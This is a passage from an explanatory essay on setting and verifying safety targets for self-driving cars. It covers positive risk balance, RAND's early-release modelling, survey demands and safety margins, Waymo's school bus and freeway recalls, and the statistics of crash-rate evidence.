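The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment of March 2026, goes further for cars that park themselves. It requires an automated valet parking system to avoid all collisions with people, vehicles or obstacles in its path, including those that suddenly move into it. No human driver could promise that on an open road, but it is more realistic in a car park, where the system may not exceed 30 km/h and the maker must set a lower limit if the layout requires one. Hard braking from 30 km/h takes more than four metres, which is too far if a child can step out from between parked cars three metres ahead. From 10 km/h it takes half a metre, plus the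 distance the car covers before the brakes respond.

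## Deciding how much safer, and for whom

A human baseline specifies which driver the system must beat, but not by how much. An ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry gave a minimum in 2017, holding that licensing an automated system is justifiable only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission called this a positive balance of risks, and engineers now call it positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, note that German carmakers in particular use it as their guide to acceptable safety.

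A machine that did 1% less harm than people would satisfy the commission's rule. Under a stricter rule, more people would die in ordinary crashes while makers improve the software. But a 1% margin is risky, because a maker who expects that improvement could easily be wrong and release a machine that is worse than a human driver.

### The case for releasing early

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the think tank RAND, made the best-known argument against waiting in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared releasing self-driving cars that are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting did not save more lives under any of the conditions they explored, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

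The model in Kalra and Groves's *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) calculates road deaths year by year, with and without automated cars. The user chooses how fast the cars spread, how safe they are at first, how fast they improve and how much people drive. Kalra and Groves stress that the model does not predict any of these inputs. Its results are only as accurate as the user's guesses, so they ran it on 500 different futures.

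RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two possible futures. In the first, self-driving cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They improve with driving experience and are about 90% safer by 2035. After 40 years they account for 80% of all driving, and by 2070 they have saved 1.1 million American lives. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect, which takes until 2040. Buyers trust these cars more, so the cars reach 80% of driving in 30 years, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070.

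A simpler version of the calculation shows which assumptions matter. Suppose human drivers would kill 40,000 people every year, and adoption and safety both increase linearly at the rates RAND describes.

| Policy | What happens | Lives saved in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Release at 10% safer | The cars become 90% safer in 15 years | 840,000 |
| Wait for 90% | Without wide release, this takes 20 years | 430,000 |
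| Wait for 90% | This takes 15 years, as fast as with release | 580,000 |
| Wait for 90% | This takes 5 years | 860,000 |
| Release at 10% safer | A ban takes the cars off the road from year 2 to year 22, and they return 90% safer | 380,000 |

In the third row, improvement does not depend on release, yet waiting still leads to about 260,000 more deaths. Most of these occur because drivers take decades to replace their cars, so a late start leaves fewer automated cars on the road in every later year. Waiting does no harm in the fourth row because the delay is short. Early release would also save about 860,000 lives if the cars improved that fast. Kalra and Groves found the same exception, but thought it implausible that cars could improve rapidly without wide release.

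Waymo's record makes half of that exception look more plausible. Its cars crashed far less often than human drivers even when Waymo had fewer cars than a large city has taxis, so large safety gains do not seem to require millions of cars. But the gains did not come quickly, since Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009.

The last row covers a public backlash. Groves warned that the technology might "get put on ice for 20 years" if people were not ready for the first deaths, according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*. A ban that long would make early release slightly worse than waiting, but a 20-year wait would be the better choice only if the ban were more than about 88% likely.

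A short delay is easier to defend. Postponing everything by three years costs about 86,000 lives in this example, while a ban costs about 460,000. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a ban by roughly 19 percentage points, say from 25% to 6%. Kalra reached a similar view, telling RAND that the right answer probably lies between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". (RAND discloses that her husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving company, and says that this had no influence on the research.)

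The argument for early release also assumes that the cars are 10% safer than human drivers. If they turn out to be more dangerous, today's road users bear extra risk so that future ones can benefit, which Koopman and Widen regard as ethically controversial even if total harm falls in the long run.

### What people ask for

Members of the public want a much larger margin than 10%. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people. Some rated how acceptable various levels of risk from self-driving cars would be, and others did the same for human-driven cars. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be equally tolerable. Their risk had to be about a hundred times lower than the current risk on the roads for half of the respondents to find it broadly acceptable.

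People compare self-driving cars with their own driving. In *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?* (2019), Michael Nees found that most American drivers in an online sample rated themselves as safer than average. Most also wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they believed they were before they would ride in it, buy it or allow it on public roads.

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three further studies of the causes, with 4,566 people. They found the same high opinion of one's own driving, along with algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it performs as well as a person. Both proved hard to change, which suggests that a maker can't count on advertising to bring the demands down.

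Some drivers who think they are better than average are right. In the earlier example, sober, attentive people crashed once per million miles, half as often as the average driver. A car that is 10% safer than average would crash 1.8 times per million miles, so a sober, attentive driver who switched to it would face nearly twice as many crashes. Such a driver who asks for a car twice as safe as the average driver is asking only to stay as safe as they are now.

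The survey answers are less useful for deciding what a regulator should require. Respondents give up nothing by asking for a car a hundred times safer, and the people who die before it arrives are mostly strangers to them. A car twice as safe benefits a person whom a drunk driver would otherwise have hit, whatever respondents prefer. Surveys can help a regulator estimate the chance of a backlash, which belongs in the calculation above, and help a carmaker judge whether people will ride in its cars.

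### A margin for being wrong

Philip Koopman argues for a large margin on engineering grounds. Engineers make a bridge stronger than the expected load requires because the load may be heavier or the steel weaker than they think. A maker of driverless cars faces more uncertainty. Human crash rates vary greatly, and Koopman and Widen cite a fivefold difference in deaths per mile between the safest and most dangerous types of road in Pennsylvania. Deaths are also too rare for anyone to measure a new car's death rate before launch, since human drivers in the United States cause only about one per 74 million miles.

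Koopman therefore argues for cars about ten times safer than human drivers. He suggests that designers aim for a hundred times safer, because he assumes that prediction errors and unlucky circumstances could easily make the cars ten times less safe than planned. He doesn't expect anyone to guarantee the higher figure.

Some of his reasons concern the company more than the public. He points out that driverless car crashes get more press coverage than ordinary crashes, and that a single defect could expose a maker to claims over an entire fleet. A careful company would consider both, but neither is a good reason for a regulator to hold back a car that would save lives.

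Uncertainty justifies a safety margin, which the maker can calculate. Suppose the target is half the human crash rate and the maker's predicted rate could be too low by a factor of three. The maker should then design for a sixth of the human rate, because three times a sixth is a half. If the maker designed for only a 10% improvement on the human rate and the prediction was too low by a factor of 1.5, the car would crash 35% more often than people do. The margin can shrink as evidence from the road reduces the uncertainty.

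The proposals are easier to compare on one scale. The last column assumes that automated cars do all the driving and that human drivers would otherwise have killed 40,000 people a year.

| Times as safe as the average driver | Who proposes it | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Kalra and Groves, for early release | About 36,000 |
| 2 | The sober driver in the example | 20,000 |
| 4 to 5 | Liu and colleagues' respondents, as tolerable | 8,000 to 10,000 |
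| 10 | Koopman, as the result to achieve | 4,000 |
| 100 | Koopman, as a design aim, and half of Liu's respondents | 400 |

Kalra and Groves's 75% and 90% policies correspond to cars four and ten times as safe as human drivers. The level of safety the public calls tolerable is therefore close to one that, according to RAND, would lead to many avoidable deaths if regulators waited for it. Going from 1.1 to 2 times as safe saves 16,000 lives a year, while going from 10 to 100 times as safe saves 3,600, so a regulator has much better grounds for waiting for the first improvement than for the second.

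### When the total falls and one group loses

All of these margins apply to total harm, which can fall while one group gets hurt more often. Suppose traffic in a region kills 1,000 people a year, and automated cars protect their occupants very well but detect pedestrians poorly after dark.

| People killed each year | Human drivers | Automated cars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 800 | 200 | −75% |
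| Pedestrians | 200 | 300 | +50% |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | −50% |

The cars are twice as safe as human drivers and easily achieve a positive risk balance. But a hundred more pedestrians die every year, and many of them will never have ridden in an automated car. Koopman and Widen call this risk transfer. They would not accept it, especially where it affects a vulnerable group such as children, road workers or people with disabilities. A 2020 European Commission ethics report, which they cite, also recommends that no category of road user face a greater risk than before.

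Someone who counts only lives would reply that stopping these cars kills 500 people a year to protect 100. The reply is strongest if everybody drives and walks about equally, because then each person's risk falls by half, and it is weaker if drivers and pedestrians are mostly different people. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a hypothetical case in which affluent passengers are never killed and poorer pedestrians die three times as often as now. Using American figures, total deaths would still fall by more than 40%, but everyone killed would be a pedestrian who got nothing from the change.

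A regulator can usually choose something between allowing such a car everywhere and banning it. Suppose the maker needs six months to improve how the car detects pedestrians. Releasing it everywhere at once would save 300 occupants in that time and kill 50 extra pedestrians, for a net saving of 250 lives. If half of the saved occupants were on motorways, where almost nobody walks, releasing it only there would save 150 people without putting any pedestrian at greater risk. That net saving is 100 lives smaller than with full release, and anyone who defends the pedestrians' limit should be willing to state that loss. But the loss is much smaller than the 250 lives given up by keeping the cars off every road.

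### Waymo and the school buses

No one died when Waymo's cars failed to stop for school buses, but the failures show that a fleet with good overall safety figures can still have an unsafe behaviour that doesn't show up in those figures. In December 2025, a company spokesperson said that Waymo's cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). In the same statement, the company announced a recall because the cars had repeatedly driven past buses stopped for children.

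NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. A long-standing feature kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to get out of the way while the red lights were still flashing.

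Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, identified the cause in October and finished updating the fleet on 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

Nobody was hit in these events, so a regulator who looked only at crash and injury rates would have seen no change in September. The problem came to light because Waymo monitored its own cars and school buses in Austin carry cameras that record passing vehicles. NHTSA opened its first investigation in October after press reports. A citywide crash record from earlier in the year would also have been little help, because it covered software that did not yet have the fault.

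The update did not end the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools recorded six. Education Week (2026) put Austin's count at 23 by January, with violations continuing after the recall. At least one of these later violations had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed, because a remote agent had wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals.

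On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The query is still open and could lead to a further recall.

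Neither side's figure is a failure rate. The faulty software was on the road for about two months before the update, and the investigation continued for almost a year after it, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if they became much rarer. Waymo's eight months without a citation include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A useful figure would be the number of illegal passes per thousand encounters with a stopped school bus, before and after the update.

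Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do before it decided on the recall. Waymo could cite this in its defense, but human drivers make these mistakes separately, while a software fault is liable to recur in every car in the fleet. The company can also correct all of its cars at once. And because the software never gets impatient, people have reason to expect it to wait for a bus.

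### Several limits instead of one

Koopman and Widen conclude that a positive risk balance is necessary but not sufficient. They add these conditions:

- The system doesn't shift risk onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups.
- It almost never drives in a way that would count as negligent in a person, and it drives defensively enough to avoid crashes that others start.
- Its maker follows the industry's own safety standards, which American law does not require.
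- No single behaviour poses an unreasonable risk, whatever the overall crash rate.
- Its maker deals openly with ethical questions, and doesn't set up test drivers or customers to take the blame.

They also warn of a "risk subsidy," in which automatic emergency braking hides the harm from a feature that makes driving more dangerous. They cite an analysis by Noah Goodall in which early users of a partial automation feature crashed an estimated 11% more often with it on than with it off.

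In his later essay, Koopman also considers the effect on transport as a whole. Cheap robotaxis could draw passengers from buses and trains, which are safer, and increase total car travel. Deaths per person could then rise even as deaths per mile fell.

Koopman treats each condition as a threshold that a system has to meet, so a very low crash rate can't make up for running red lights.

One objection is that each added condition is another test that a life-saving system could fail. If a good system has a 90% chance of passing each of eight independent tests, it has only a 43% chance of passing them all. Conditions about small groups also take the longest to show a system has met, because few members of those groups are hurt in any one year. By RAND's reasoning, people would die in human-driven cars while the maker collected the evidence.

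Koopman answers that his thresholds require only reasonably good performance, and that once a system meets them, nobody should hold it back in pursuit of perfection. His answer addresses how strict the conditions are, but not how many there are. It would help to limit the target to results for particular groups of people. Compliance with standards is evidence about how carefully the maker worked, so it belongs in the safety case. The effect on bus and train travel depends on fares and city policy, which the designer of a braking system can't control.

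A regulator can also enforce a condition without stopping the whole service. Waymo's software could drive into standing water on faster roads, so the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy (NHTSA, 2026). It also restricted freeway driving because its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed, according to NHTSA's recall notice. In both cases the taxis could keep working elsewhere, so the condition prevented far fewer trips than a general ban would have.

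### A template for the target

The table sets out a target for a robotaxi service in one city. The numbers are a starting point, and a regulator should adjust them to the local roads and the available evidence.

| Part of the target | Limit | If the service exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes that cause injury or serious damage | Half the rate of human drivers on the same streets, at the same hours and in the same weather | No new cars or districts until the rate falls |
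| Injuries to pedestrians, cyclists, children and road workers, counted separately | No higher for any group than human drivers cause per mile | Withdrawal from the places and times where that group is at risk |
| Passing a stopped school bus, running a red light, entering a flooded road or a closed work zone | None accepted | Investigation of every case, and withdrawal from those situations until the maker has shown that the remedy works |

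The first limit is half the human rate because that is the rate for sober, attentive drivers in the earlier example. A regulator with good local data on such drivers could use their rate directly. The maker should design for a stricter target, dividing the limit by the factor by which its own predictions might be off.

The second row is less demanding than the first because it only requires that no group be worse off. A service could meet it while giving nearly all of the benefit to its passengers. A city with many pedestrian deaths might reasonably ask for a reduction in those deaths as well.

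No maker can promise that a failure will never happen, so "none accepted" describes the response when one does. A percentage target would allow too many failures. If 500 cars each meet two stopped school buses a day and handle 99.9% of them correctly, one car will still drive past a stopped bus every school day. The regulator should list these behaviours before launch, keep the list short and allow for exceptions, such as when a police officer waves a car through a red light.

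In 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, a request close to the target in the third row. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to. Under this target, Waymo would have had to stop driving during those hours after the first confirmed violation, and it could have returned once the district's bus cameras showed that its cars were waiting for the buses.

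## Showing that the target has been met

An average American driver has a 99% chance of driving a million miles without killing anyone, so the same record from a driverless car is almost no evidence of how often it kills people. A service can appear to meet its target through luck, and a regulator needs to know how many miles it takes to rule that out.

### How many miles it takes

If deaths happen at random at an average rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). That chance drops to 5% when λ × n reaches about 3. After n miles without a death, a maker can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below a simple limit:

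Upper limit = 3 ÷ n

Human drivers in the United States have about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that a car's rate is no higher, its maker needs 3 ÷ 0.000000011, or about 273 million miles, without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND made this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a rate of 1.09 and arrived at 275 million miles, which would take 100 test cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph.

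Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test. It would average 1.5 deaths in 273 million miles, with only a 22% chance of having none. After one death, the distance needed rises to about 430 million miles.

It takes much longer to prove that a car is only slightly safer than human drivers. If its true death rate is 20% lower, Kalra and Paddock calculate that 5 billion miles would give an even chance of a statistically significant result, and 11 billion an 80% chance. For a 5% improvement, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles. By the same formula, a car that is 10% safer, like the ones in RAND's argument for early release, would need about 51 billion. A regulator who followed that argument would have to release the cars without knowing from road data whether they were safer than human drivers.

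Showing that a car meets its target takes less driving when the events being counted are more common. Suppose the target is half the human rate, as in the template above, and the car's true rate is a quarter of the human rate. To have an 80% chance of showing that it meets the target, the car must drive far enough that human drivers would be expected to have about 39 such events over the same distance. The table uses Waymo's estimates of human injury rates in the cities where it operates and its recent pace of about four million miles a week.

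| Event | Human rate | Miles needed | Time at Waymo's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 per million miles | 10 million | Under 3 weeks |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 185 million | 11 months |
| Death | 1.1 per 100 million miles | 3.5 billion | 17 years |

A small operator that drives 100,000 miles a week would need two years for the first row and 35 years for the second. It could set its first target for injury crashes, but it would need other evidence about serious crashes.

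### Waymo's figures

Waymo publishes a comparison of its driverless cars with human drivers on surface streets in five areas. The latest release, announced on 24 September (Waymo, 2026), covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026. Some of the counts below were calculated from the percentages and differences it gives.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
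| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% (55 fewer) |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% (841 fewer) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, and the same cars could easily have had one or six. The long-run averages that could plausibly produce a count of three range from 0.6 to 8.8, at 95% confidence. That is 1% to 15% of the human figure of 58, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

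That range treats the 58 as exact, although it is an estimate. Even if the long-run average were 8.8, the cars would miss a target of half the human rate only if the human figure were below about 17.5, less than a third of Waymo's estimate. An error that large is unlikely, though some of the adjustments described below are substantial.

The data don't support the same conclusion for every city. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would still have had a 15% chance of none.

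The figures also don't show how often the cars are involved in deaths. Waymo counts fatal crashes as serious crashes rather than listing them separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its total mileage is close to the 273 million in the first example, but that distance is enough only if nobody has died. If each of the three serious crashes had killed one person, the upper limit would be 2.9 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human average.

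A future count of deaths will include some that no driver could have prevented. In Dallas in August 2026, a man died after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, both for its own cars and for the human drivers it compares them with, so a crash like this would count against it in any of the five areas in the comparison. Dallas isn't yet one of them.

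Waymo's count of serious crashes may also rise as more police reports arrive. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report classes someone's injury as incapacitating or fatal, and it marks the case as "unknown" until it gets the report. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report from June 2026 about a speeding SUV that hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries. Waymo's total was three both before and after that crash, so the case may be pending, or the police may have rated the injury as less severe. A fourth serious crash would lower the reduction from 95% to 93%.

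### The insurance institute's count

Waymo chose the methods for its own comparison, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, the insurers' research institute, used a different method on about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, the 68% reduction mentioned at the start.

The researchers' main problem was deciding what counts as a crash. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Human drivers rarely report such scrapes to the police. They therefore asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side.

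The study started with 1,692 records from several companies, and removing duplicates left 977 incidents. It then excluded incidents on private property, incidents with a person driving, events that weren't really crashes, and two incidents with no usable description. Three researchers judged whether each of the remaining 736 was reportable, and a decision stood if two of them agreed. They discussed the rest until they reached agreement. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the crash usually didn't count.

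The researchers judged only 159 of the 736 incidents to be reportable or possibly reportable. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel. The police had been involved in 68% of the incidents that the researchers considered clearly reportable and 16% of those they rejected, so the researchers' judgements were fairly consistent with what people did.

The researchers' method is subjective, but the main result doesn't depend on a few borderline decisions. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents in the sample, and the researchers rejected 308. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if they had wrongly rejected 139 of those, or 45%. If they had wrongly rejected 38, Waymo would miss a target of half the human rate. On the other hand, 39 of the 64 crashes they counted were only "maybe" reportable, and without them Waymo's rate would have been 88% lower than the human rate.

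The results varied by city:

| Area | Waymo's miles | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | All crashes | Injury crashes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −81% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −77% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% | No Waymo injuries |

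The Austin figure is based on two crashes, compared with an expected 1.9 for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and, by its own comparison, has had 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

San Francisco's 35% needs a different explanation, because 25 crashes are enough for a rough estimate. The cause may be California's human crash records, since Waymo (2025) notes that the state's police reports systematically leave out crashes that only damage property. In the institute's data, about half of the human crashes in the San Francisco area involved an injury, compared with fewer than a third in Phoenix, as you'd expect if many minor crashes were missing. On injury crashes alone, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco was 76%, close to the other cities,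 though that figure is based on only five Waymo crashes.

The overall figure also combines cities in different proportions for Waymo and human drivers. More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, while the human miles were split almost evenly between Phoenix and Los Angeles, with fewer from the other two cities. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city changes the 68% to 67%.

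### What moves the results

About a third of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, according to a federal estimate. Waymo raises the human rate for crashes with any injury to allow for this. Without the adjustment, the expected number of such crashes for human drivers would be about 700 instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The estimate is national, and reporting may differ from city to city. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious crashes, where it would only increase the 95% reduction.

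**Crashes or vehicles.** A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two vehicles. Waymo counts its own vehicles, so a fair comparison has to count human-driven vehicles too. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the lower number would make its cars look much worse than they are.

**Street mix.** A service that drives mostly downtown needs a baseline of human crash rates downtown, just as one that stays off motorways needs a baseline that excludes them. Waymo therefore divides each city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each area by how much its own cars drive there.

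In San Francisco, the human rate depends heavily on the area chosen. Waymo puts it at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the institute's figure is about 1.3. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains part of the gap, and geography probably explains much of the rest, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the dense city itself. Waymo's latest San Francisco rate of 0.67 is still 47% below the institute's figure, which would just miss a target of half the human rate. This comparison understates Waymo's advantage, because its 0.67 includes injuries that nobody reported to the police.

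Neither comparison adjusts for time of day, because the data on human mileage don't include it. Crash rates are higher late at night. In the institute's study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If this difference is because Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night, both comparisons understate how safe the cars are.

Both comparisons exclude freeways, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate result. A regulator therefore can't use the 82% or the 68% to judge freeway driving, where crashes are rarer per mile but happen at higher speeds.

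In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the institute's study, the Waymo car was empty. About 19% of those crashes involved a known or possible injury, compared with 45% of the crashes with passengers. If every car had been occupied and the 45% rate had applied throughout, there would have been about 40% more injury crashes. Applying the same increase to Waymo's latest figures would shrink the reduction from 82% to about 75%. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments were also 82% less frequent. Empty cars therefore explain only a small part of the difference.

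The mileage comes from Waymo, and the institute relied on it too. If Waymo had overstated its miles by a ninth, the reduction in injury crashes would be 80% instead of 82%. Only a far larger error would reverse the result.

### Critics and a test of the newest software

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) argues that the question isn't settled and that cities have many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. The title is still right about deaths, because no robotaxi fleet has driven enough miles to compare death rates. For injuries on surface streets, two methods with different weaknesses both show large reductions, and it would take several big errors in the same direction to cancel them. We can't tell from crash rates whether a city should put its effort into robotaxis or safer streets.

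Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped. That limits where the result applies, but a target for one operating domain needs evidence only from that domain.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, argues that Waymo's software and vehicles change too often for firm conclusions, since today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). A large mileage total could therefore hide a recent decline in safety.

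Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent and that splitting them up would leave too few crashes to analyse. But its successive releases allow a rough check. The table combines the June figures with those from Waymo's releases of data through December 2025 and through March 2026.

| Data through | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
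| December 2025 | 171 million | 38 | 3 |
| March 2026 | 221 million | 50 | 3 |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 58 | 3 |

Human drivers would have had about 20 serious crashes over the distance Waymo added in the first half of 2026, but Waymo's count didn't rise. With no events, the upper limit on the expected number of crashes is 3, or 15% of 20, so the recent software was probably at least 85% safer on this measure. Pending police reports could weaken that result, because recent cases are the most likely to be incomplete. If two of these cases turned out to be serious, the upper limit would be about 6.3, and the cars would still be at least 68% safer.

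Other people's mistakes also limit how much safer the cars can become. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious errors by other drivers. In the institute's study, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Better software can do little to stop someone from hitting a car that is waiting at a red light.

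### Has Waymo met the target?

The template in the previous section had three parts, and the evidence is different for each.

Waymo's cars almost certainly have less than half the injury-crash rate of human drivers on surface streets in the five areas combined. The template also requires a comparison at the same hours and in the same weather, which was not possible in either study.

The data have only recently become good enough to show that the cars don't cause more injuries to pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers do. In the institute's study, Waymo had three crashes with cyclists in 50 million miles. Its rate was 19% higher than the human rate, with a confidence interval from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's newer data leave little doubt, with nine cyclist injuries against an expected 65. The published comparison doesn't list children or road workers separately, so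 it can't show whether the same is true for them.

Waymo has failed the third part, which covers behaviours such as entering a closed work zone. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In another incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Sataua reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars' freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from freeways on 11 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in every city.

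Like the school bus incidents, these involved no collision, so they won't appear in any crash rate. They also happened after Waymo had made changes in response to similar incidents in May.

### What other operators publish

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes to the federal government but don't have to report how far they drive. Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, and the others don't. The institute counted 41 reportable crashes for Cruise's driverless cars before they stopped operating in 2023, but without the mileage nobody can say whether that was a good or bad record.

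The same gap prevents outsiders from calculating a crash rate for Tesla's robotaxis. Tesla has published crash figures for customers' cars using its driver assistance, but drivers in those cars are supposed to catch its errors. Those figures therefore measure F(1 − r) + N in the harm-rate formula, whereas a robotaxi without a supervisor has to be judged on F.

A crash-free record with supervisors in the cars is weaker evidence of the software's own safety when the supervisors are better. Suppose a company drives 10 million miles with a supervisor in every car and has no crashes. The upper limit on the crash rate with supervisors is 3 ÷ 10 million, or 0.3 crashes per million miles. If the supervisors catch 90% of dangerous failures, the software alone could crash up to 3 times per million miles, which is worse than the human rate of 2 in the earlier examples. If they catch 99%, it could crash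 up to 30 times per million miles.

A company can learn more from supervised driving by replaying every intervention in a simulator to see what the car would have done, as described earlier for measuring r. But that evidence depends on the simulator, and an outsider can't check it from total miles and crashes.

Teoh and colleagues want the government to require mileage reports by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately, and one clear record for each crash. They read every crash description by hand, which won't be possible for much longer as fleets grow. The June 2025 rule change reduced the number of trivial reports, but it also made minor crashes harder to compare with human driving. According to Waymo, a minor crash with less than $1,000 of damage must now be reported if the driverless car hit another vehicle, but not if another vehicle hit it. No data on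 human drivers follow that rule, so Waymo has stopped publishing a comparison for crashes that only damage property.

### Evidence before release

None of this road data exists when a company first wants to remove the supervisor. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide the evidence, and suggested adding simulation, tests of particular scenarios and pilot studies.

Simulation helps because dangerous situations are rare on the road. Suppose a child runs out in front of a car once every million miles. A test fleet would have to drive 10 billion miles to meet 10,000 such children, but a simulator can quickly produce 10,000 variations of the encounter. If the software hits no child in any of them, the upper limit on its crash rate is 3 in 10,000 encounters, or 3 such crashes in 10 billion miles.

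That impressive number is correct only if the simulated children, brakes and sensors behave like real ones, and if children run out once every million miles. It also covers only one kind of danger, so the engineers have to list all the others, and the rule of three applies to that list too. If the fleet has driven its last 10 million miles without meeting a new kind of dangerous situation, unlisted kinds could still turn up as often as once every 3.3 million miles. The software may handle most of them, but nobody has tested it on them.

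The simulations of fatal Arizona crashes described earlier tested how the software responds to someone else's mistake. Waymo also simulated the software in place of the drivers who started such crashes, and it avoided all of them. Obeying the speed limit and driving sober is enough to avoid many crashes that reckless drivers start, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Human crashes are also a poor guide to mistakes that only software makes. Testing on them would not have revealed that the cars would pull away from stopped school buses to avoid blocking the buses.

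A safety case brings such evidence together. It begins with a claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use, breaks this down into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Waymo's top claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk". The company sets acceptance criteria for different hazards and checks each new version of its software against them before release. Part of a simple safety case for a robotaxi might look like this:

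| Claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects pedestrians at night | Track tests and recordings of night driving | The recordings contain few people in wheelchairs or dark clothes |
| It copes when another driver runs a red light | Thousands of simulated variations | Real drivers swerve in ways the simulated ones don't |
| It can stop safely after a fault | Engineers disconnect sensors and computers on a track | Two parts fail at once |
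| It will have fewer than 0.1 serious crashes per million miles | An estimate that combines all the hazards | Nobody listed one of the hazards |

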